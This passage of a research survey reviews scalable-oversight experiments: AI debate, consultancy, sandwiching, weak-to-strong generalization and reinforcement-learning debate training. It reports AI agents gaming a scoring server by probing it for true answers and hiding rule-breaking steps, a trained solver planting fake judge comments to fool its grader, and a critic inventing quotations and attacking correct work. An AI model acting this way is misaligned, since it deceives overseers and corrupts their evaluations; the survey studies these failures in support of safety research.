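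This experiment came closer to training than the earlier ones. For each turn, the debater, usually GPT-4-Turbo, wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers varied the number of versions and the models to get debaters of different strengths. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped its opponent. But when the judge heard from a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

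Khan and colleagues describe this as weak evidence that the best possible debating would favor the truth. Picking the best of 16 drafts puts some pressure on debaters to win, but it selects only from what the model already tends to write, so it can't find a trick the model would never produce by itself. They also note that their models had already been through training that encourages honesty, so the experiment provides little evidence about a deceptive model.

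### What a quotation settles

In one QuALITY story, several people are trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. A debater can largely settle the argument by quoting the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

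The judge can rely on that sentence because software has confirmed that it appears in the story, and because the judge understands it as well as the debaters do. Without the software check, as Khan and colleagues point out, a liar could invent an entire rival plot and the judge would have no way to notice. The judge understands the sentence equally well because the design, like the game with handwritten digits, replaces the gap in capability between debaters and judge with a gap in information.

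The 2018 proposal was meant to cover questions for which neither condition holds. In the OpenAI experiments, for example, one argument was about which of two pipes squirts water farther. A verified quotation from a physics textbook would prove that Bernoulli's principle is in the book, but not that the debater had applied it correctly, which was what the judge needed help with.

Quotations alone don't explain the results of the reading experiments. Human advisers revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and debaters only 3.5 percent, yet judges did better with the debaters. It evidently mattered that each debater had a reason to quote what the other left out.

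The design also limits how long a debate can usefully run. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), Sam Bowman, a coauthor of the QuALITY experiments, explains that in a long enough debate, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore them. At 500 characters of quotation per round, quoting an average story of 27,700 characters would take about 55 rounds.

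Bowman also wants judges to stay near 50–50 until one side has made a complete case, which he expects to be "pretty close to a proof" in many successful debates. This is safer than rewarding whoever argued better, but he acknowledges that it doesn't work for the kind of question the 2018 paper aimed at, where the full argument is too long to write out.

### Giving the judge the whole problem

Researchers can also create a gap between judge and debaters by showing the judge everything and making the debaters more capable. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues did this by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and problems involving images. The results were much less favorable to debate than those from the experiments with hidden stories. Debate did somewhat better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin.

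Debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer alone. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, it could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton's team suggested that models trained to answer questions may be unprepared to judge debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal published in May 2026, offers a more specific explanation. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The two may then exchange replies before a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees both the problem and the solution, so there is no hidden evidence to reveal. The paper compares this setup with one in which an adviser proposes a solution and defends it without a critic.

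They measured the judge's decisions with macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", precision is the share of those verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of such solutions that the judge identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 values, prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

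A later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they updated in June 2026, adds mathematics problems.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Full debate | One critique, no replies | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
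| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

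In the original five tests on code and logic, debate helped in the three where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and debate made no measurable difference. The judges in those two tests also did less of their own checking when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge had done its own verification for 67–82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16–31 percent with one, when it mostly summarized what the others had said.

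Where debate worked, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. This is useful because a model trained on the judge's decisions would otherwise be rewarded for faulty work. But almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. On those three pairs, judges with and without access to the replies gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time.

It isn't clear how much supervising the judge did. When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. In the follow-up, the judges' recall fell sharply when the critic was wrong, for instance from 0.875 to 0.466 with the larger Qwen models. Problems that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the judges' behavior was "rubber stamping". If a developer trusts the critic that much, they could use it as the judge. Otherwise,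 they need to know what happens when the critic misleads the judge on purpose, which these experiments gave it no reason to do.

### People who start with the wrong answer

The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose juries were discussed earlier, tested human judges without hiding a text from them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief that would probably lead them to a wrong answer. For example, somebody who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to be wrong about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s.

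People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read one debate, but it didn't improve after they talked to a single adviser (51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference well within chance). So debate helped people who could not look up a quotation, which is the best evidence so far that its benefit for human judges doesn't depend on a hidden text. The judges who read a debate were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time on questions with only two answers. People with verified quotations and weeks of practice reached 88 percent accuracy, but the questions and participants were too different for a direct comparison.

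Most of the language models didn't benefit from reading the debates. When the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than a coin toss.

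Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies something the judge doesn't know. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, and one of the two debaters then spent three turns arguing against what they knew. This explanation fits the stronger models better than Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve. The gap between judge and debaters was presumably largest for people, who did better with debate, but it was also large for Gemma, which did much worse. Researchers therefore can't predict whether debate will help from the size of the gap alone, because the result also depends on whether the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one.

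### Who picks the side

The proposal lets debaters choose their side freely, but the QuALITY experiments and the 2026 experiment with 507 people did not, and neither did the game with handwritten digits. Michael's team wanted to be sure that one debater was right and the other wrong, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether judges can recognize the truth. Bowman's further reason is that we can't assume a model will choose the answer its evidence best supports. He compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

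Both are good reasons in a test, but the results then show only how often a debater that holds the right answer can defend it, not which answer the debater would pick.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, did let models choose their side. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They first established which answers each of four models gave consistently. Then they described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with its answer, and asked which side it wanted to argue.

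The models tended to switch to the side they expected the judge to like. But they were more persuasive when arguing for their original view, at least to the real judge, a language model that the researchers had told to be objective. Nobody can say whether the models' choices were honest in the proposal's sense, because the questions have no agreed answer. The choices do show that letting a model pick its side isn't enough to make it argue for its original view. Debate training is supposed to discourage such switching by making an answer that merely pleases the judge lose to an opponent who exposes it.

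Other researchers have let debaters keep some choice over what they argue. In 2024, Kenton's team tried "open debate", in which one debater picked its answer and the other had to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic agree. A commenter on their follow-up objected that this was no longer adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The team accepted that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial versions under training. The disagreement is hard to avoid because a critic that must always object will sometimes have to attack a correct solution, but if it can agree whenever it likes, the experiment may contain no dishonest debater for the judge to catch.

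### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Michael's team designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to be convincing whether or not it is right. They acknowledge that a real model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

That proportion has a large effect on the comparison. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40 percent of the time, so the judges were right in the other 60 percent. If advisers were honest in exactly half the sessions, an overall accuracy of 74 percent implies that judges were right about 88 percent of the time with honest ones. Now suppose that a fraction h of advisers are honest and the judges behave as before:

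accuracy = 0.88h + 0.60(1 − h)

This reaches debate's 84 percent when h is about 0.86. If advisers were honest that often, a judge could do slightly better than debate by always believing them. Consultancy with assigned answers is a fair test of whether an opponent helps against an adviser who may be lying, but a poor guide to whether debate would improve on a model that usually gives right answers.

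In open consultancy, an alternative that the researcher Fabien Roger described in 2024, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, as a model would in ordinary use. Debate is less likely to beat this alternative, since most of the advice may be correct, but it still did better in five of the eight tests by Elasky and colleagues. The commenter who questioned their method also worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because advisers make judges approve too often and macro-F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts. The team recalculated the results with a measure that gives any judge who guesses at random a score of zero, and the five improvements remained.

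Even open consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate. In five of the eight tests in the paper's table, judges did worse after hearing the adviser's defense than when they saw only the solution. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who saw only the solution scored 0.750, so debate led only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score. Debate had a clear advantage over the solution alone in four tests, which were the two on logic and the two with the larger Qwen models.

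The simplest baseline is to have the judge answer the question directly, and how useful this is depends on the experiment's design. A judge that can't see the story can do little more than guess, so almost any information will look helpful. The baseline is much harder to beat when the judge can see the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85.3 percent of the science and technology questions correctly before any debate, and a developer would have had no reason to add one.

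None of these comparisons isolates the effect of debaters replying to each other. Researchers can test that with double consultancy, where two advisers defend opposite answers without responding to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used this method with trained debaters. Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test with one critique and no replies, and full debate did no better than the single critique.

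### From training method to question answering

The 2018 proposal uses debates to train a model that then answers questions without a debate. The experiments here instead hold a debate when a question is asked and measure whether the judge answers correctly.

High judge accuracy is useful, but an average doesn't show what training would reward. If a judge is right in 88 percent of debates and the mistakes are random, the honest debater is still more likely to win on every question. But if the judge is always wrong on the same 12 percent of questions, training will teach debaters to lie on those.

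The finding that replies add nothing is also hard to apply to training. A reply can help by telling the judge something new, which is the effect Elasky and colleagues measured. The prospect of a reply can also help, because a debater who expects an opponent to expose a lie has a reason not to tell it. A model that hasn't been trained through debate has never lost one, so it hasn't learned to avoid such lies. The team explicitly limits its conclusion to judging with existing models.

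The human debaters, by contrast, could learn which lies failed, because they debated for months, saw the results, and competed for places on a leaderboard. The judges were learning too, since they found out the right answer after every debate. Michael and colleagues still couldn't rule out a stronger dishonest strategy that their debaters had failed to find. They thought settling this might take AI debaters under much more pressure to win.

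## Using non-experts and small models to stand in for human supervisors

Researchers have built two tests that suit any oversight method. These can show how debate would do against recursive reward modeling, which comparing debate with consultancy can't. In both tests, a weaker overseer supervises a stronger model on a task with known answers. In sandwiching the overseers are people without expertise, and in weak-to-strong generalization the overseer is a small language model.

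### Non-experts with a model to help them

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to a model whose ability at a task falls between that of non-experts, who can't do the task reliably, and experts, who can. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both medical research and a lot of misinformation. They aren't allowed to consult doctors or the medical literature.

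If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the work of a system that outperforms the best experts.

The first such experiment, run in 2022, used a chat model from Anthropic. Some participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a collection that runs from high-school to professional level. Others had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story it was about. The researchers used answer keys instead of bringing in experts, and took the experts' accuracy from published estimates.

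| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, voting as a group | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they didn't match the experts. They were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

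Each task began with five participants, and the researchers removed one from each. Working alone, one got 84 percent on the exam questions and the other got 89 percent on the stories, better than the model. Keeping them would have broken the design, since they weren't non-experts in any useful sense, but removing them also excluded the people the model was least likely to help.

Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers would have to decide without an answer key when a method was reliable enough to trust. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that making that decision without answers is one of the main difficulties sandwiching is supposed to reproduce.

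### What a conversation leaves out

The participants became fairly skilled at questioning the model. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each answer option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so the model couldn't adjust one reply to fit another. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

Plain conversation with a model still relies on human judgment, but it leaves out the part of each 2018 proposal that was supposed to make oversight scale. There was no opponent with a reason to expose a false answer, as there is in debate, and no assistant trained on an earlier round of human judgments, as there is in recursive reward modeling. Participants could ask subquestions, as in amplification, but no model then learned from the combined answer. Bowman and colleagues called plain conversation a "trivial baseline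 strategy" and hoped that others would test debate and recursive reward modeling in the same way. They thought debate would be a harder and more realistic test, because a debater defending a wrong answer has a reason to mislead people.

Sandwiching also needs experts whom the researchers can trust, as Leike pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The test stops working once a model does a task as well as the experts, because nobody better at the task is left to check the result.

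### A small model as the teacher

In 2023, OpenAI took people out of the experiment altogether. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on true answers, which made it a mediocre supervisor, and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
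3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true answers, to find out how well it could do.

They called their measure of success the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72 percent, and the copy trained on true answers gets 90 percent. The method has recovered (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4, or 40 percent of the gap. A score of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as the copy trained on true answers. The measure doesn't show how many mistakes remain, since accuracies of 88, 88.8 and 90 percent would also give 0.4. Researchers have since used the measure for other methods, including debate training, which recovered 45 percent of the gap in one experiment.

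Burns and colleagues explain that a student can beat the teacher it is learning to copy because the student, a large model, has already learned a good deal about the task from its earlier training on text. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which task it should do. The right answers may be easier for it to learn than the teacher's particular mistakes.

How well this worked depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher, the strongest student typically recovered about 25 percent, or nearly 80 percent when training also encouraged it to stay confident in answers that contradicted the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved the chess results but helped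 little on the language questions.

The worst results came from the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and the chain of models didn't help. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

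### Learning well from poor supervision

The 2018 proposals try to give the overseer better judgment. Burns and colleagues accept that the supervision will be poor and ask whether a model can learn the right thing from it anyway. Their approach does not depend on decomposability or the truth advantage, because nobody splits up a task or argues a case. It assumes that the strong model's knowledge already includes the right answer and that the model will settle on it. The two approaches could be combined, with critics or debaters improving the labels and generalization making up for the remaining errors.

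Burns and colleagues list two ways in which the future problem may be harder than their version of it:

- **Human mistakes may be easier to copy.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A model trained on human labels could learn to answer as a person would, errors and all. The models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes.
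- **The answers were partly in the training text.** People can already do these tasks and have written about them online. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out of a model.

Both differences could make the results look too good. The researchers also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They never trained a system to maximize the predicted reward, so they did not test whether such a system would exploit the models' remaining errors.

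When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Researchers who had the true answers could stop training at the best moment, but Burns and colleagues point out that this is cheating, since real overseers won't have those answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for this explanation of the decline, finding that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and from training the student too closely on the teacher's labels.

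### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few overseers with a few stronger models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how the odds change with the size of the capability gap. They had many language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess players have. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

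1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in 11. But a 400-point gap in general ability may produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so the researchers also compared the models' game ratings with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer.

They used these results to predict what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. This is the idea behind recursive reward modeling and amplification. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 percent of the time all succeed only 51 percent of the time. The table gives the predictions for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the number of steps with the best odds of success.

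| Game | What the Guard has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate was the most successful of the four, but a judge would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing. Better evidence for debate is that more capable models made better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at winning, partly because they were arguing against each other.

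The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps of oversight and calculated the rest, assuming the trends they fitted would continue. The Houdinis were also following instructions to play a part, and none had been trained against a Guard. The results are more useful for comparing games than for estimating the chance that oversight of a real system would fail.

### When the measure becomes the target

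Burns and colleagues used the performance gap recovered to compare a handful of human-designed methods. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize the same measure by finding ways to supervise a small open model with an even smaller one. The task was again to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

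Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. In the earlier example, a score of 0.97 would mean 89.1 percent accuracy, with a ceiling of 90 percent.

One method scored 0.75 by throwing away half of the weak model's labels and keeping mainly those that fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, corrected the doubtful ones using the strong model's own preferences, and trained on the result.

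The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher after finding that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out the true answer for a single example by changing their prediction and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

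Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. The team also tried the two best methods on other tasks. The best recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When the team tried the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The strong model's own preferences were too faint there to correct the labels. Wen and Qiu's team suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked.

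The 0.97 is good evidence that agents can recover almost all of the performance gap for one pair of models on one dataset, but much weaker evidence about supervising superhuman AI. A method can score well by producing the right labels, even if the weak supervisor contributed nothing. The researchers could catch the cheating because they had the true answers and could understand what the agents had done. On a task humans can't supervise, they couldn't calculate the score, because measuring the ceiling requires true answers.

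Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that a supervision method discovered this way could help train agents to judge research with no clear measure of success. The method would have to transfer from tasks with answer keys to tasks without them, which is a bigger step than transferring from chat to code.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made the score harder to game. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and the score was their geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one fails to improve. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

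For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved the hidden benchmark. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The researchers excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The agents and the monitor that approved their code were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed the same tricks the agents did.

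These safeguards work because researchers already have benchmarks for deception and flattery. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for that reason and contrast them with scalable oversight, where progress is much harder to measure.

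## Training debaters by reinforcement learning

The 2018 proposal relies on training to make a debater's first answer honest. Experiments with people or existing models skip this training, so they can't test the assumption that training finds honest strategies (the learnable equilibrium). Only training debaters can test it, and until 2026 nobody had published an experiment that trained language models to debate answers they chose themselves.

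### Why training came so late

When Irving and colleagues wrote the proposal, dialogue systems were too weak to debate in ordinary language. By 2023 they could hold a conversation, but Anthropic (2023) reported that its earlier attempts had run into trouble because models didn't engage with the other side. Its researchers therefore started with debates in which each side made one long argument and neither replied. They trained models on 1,586 two-choice questions from QuALITY, the reading test in which debaters see a story that the judge can't. In early results, the judge's accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later described the project as having failed to show a significant gain.

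That 2024 paper, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, describes the first debate training that clearly helped a judge. They used the same reading questions and a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which debated copies of itself. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two speeches, played both debates to the end, used the judge's final confidence to decide which speech was better, and trained the model to prefer speeches like it. The judge became four percentage points more accurate, and the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

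Letting the two sides reply to each other made judges only slightly more accurate. Judges were right in 77 percent of debates and 75 percent of double consultancies, where the sides never reply to each other. The researchers also assigned the sides, so training could make a debater better at defending an answer but couldn't change which answer it gave. The 2018 proposal needs training to change the answers debaters give.

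Cost was another obstacle. Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues, who trained debaters in 2026, estimated that one run of 100 training steps with a fairly small model cost about $250. Comparing four designs three times each would cost $3,000, and using a larger model could cost ten times as much. Suitable tasks are also scarce. Researchers need tasks that have answers they can score and that leave the model room to improve, but developers have already trained their models heavily on many suitable datasets.

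### Picking winners instead of training them

In 2026, a research group called Arcadia Alignment tried to predict where training would lead without actually training a model. It used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the one that scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model judged them all.

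The researchers could then calculate what a player under more pressure to win would choose, without generating any more text. Suppose a solver draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that the judge likes best. Its chance of ending up with the solution ranked r from the bottom is:

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solver picks the judge's favorite 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a single draw.

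This takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, compared with $250 for a training run. But it works on leading commercial models, and the researchers can optimize one player without optimizing the other.

The experiment used 28 questions from collections of programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. If that also held in training, developers could use a fixed critic and skip the adversarial self-play on which the 2018 proposal relies.

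Arcadia Alignment doesn't go that far. Its estimates become noisy under strong pressure, and a small benefit from better critics could have gone unnoticed. Best-of-N sampling also treats every question separately, so it can't reproduce how a model in training can discover a trick that fools the judge on almost any question and then use it everywhere.

### Better solutions, dishonest critiques

Wells's team trained both debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. One copy of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed a solution, and another copy criticized it. In the shorter version of the debate, the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the longer version, the proposer could first reply, and the critic had the last word. The proposer received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic when the judge rejected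 it. The judge stayed fixed during training, and in the main runs it was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the debaters.

With this judge, both versions of debate produced more accurate solutions than training a proposer without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. The differences disappeared when Qwen judged its own copies, because it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

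Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution. It called correct ones incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof", in increasingly emotional language. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed that a solution appeared correct, waited for the proposer's reply, and used its last turn to declare the solution wrong. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge became much less accurate in these debates, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The same happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

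The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse, partly because of how the team calculated rewards. The proposer made eight attempts at each question, and training reinforced the attempts that earned more than the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to produce them. This signal disappears only when the critic makes the judge as likely to reject a correct solution as a wrong one.

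The evidence for the improvement is thin. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers say they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also limited each response to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, suspect this limit artificially weakened a model that could otherwise have solved most of the problems from the start.

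### A Gemini model and its weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, who published their results in August 2026, chose harder mathematics problems, which neither the model they trained nor its judge could reliably solve. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, got 66.7 percent of the test problems right on its own. The trained model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

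The researchers call the solver Alice and the critic Bob. One model plays both roles, with different instructions:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of limited length.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favor. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

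If six of the eight verdicts favor Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers compared this method with training on the true answers and with a single-player baseline, in which the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique.

At its best, the single-player model solved 72.6 percent of the test problems. The model trained through debate reached 74.7 percent, and training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent. In the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced, debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap:

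(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain behind that figure is about two percentage points, and the 77.3 percent comes from a single training run. The researchers estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After its peak, the single-player model got worse as training continued, while the debate model stayed close to its best. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves because developers without the true answers can't tell when a model is at its best, so they need a method that still performs well if they train too long.

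The single-player model declined because it learned to fool the judge. Alice began adding comments to her solutions, written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less.

To track this, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge identifies, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN is the number of right answers it rejects, the coefficient is:

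(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.58. If Alice learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, it falls to 0.19, while the judge's accuracy falls only from 85 to 75 percent. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

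Bob had to learn alongside Alice for this to work. In preliminary runs, critics that never changed did no better than the single-player baseline, and sometimes worse, whereas an ordinary critic was enough in the best-of-N experiments. One possible explanation is that a solver trained for long enough against a fixed critic learns a universal trick that the critic never objects to and that sampling can't find. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

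Rebuttals also helped in some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that they hardly changed a judge's verdicts when the debaters were untrained. With the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from letting Alice reply. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal kept the judge more accurate and left Alice with more correct solutions, nearly matching the results of debate without a rebuttal under the standard judge.

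### How the critic won

When Bob's critiques had no length limit, he wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to favor long critiques, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers prevented this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for going over.

Within the limits, Bob found many real gaps in Alice's reasoning. He also complained about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he almost never did. The usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. A second version told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, but if he found no error, he could honestly point the judge to the part of the solution most worth checking. Both versions produced the same aggressive critic, because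 the reward was the same.

Bob invented quotations when debating before the weakened judge and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and made accusations of her own.

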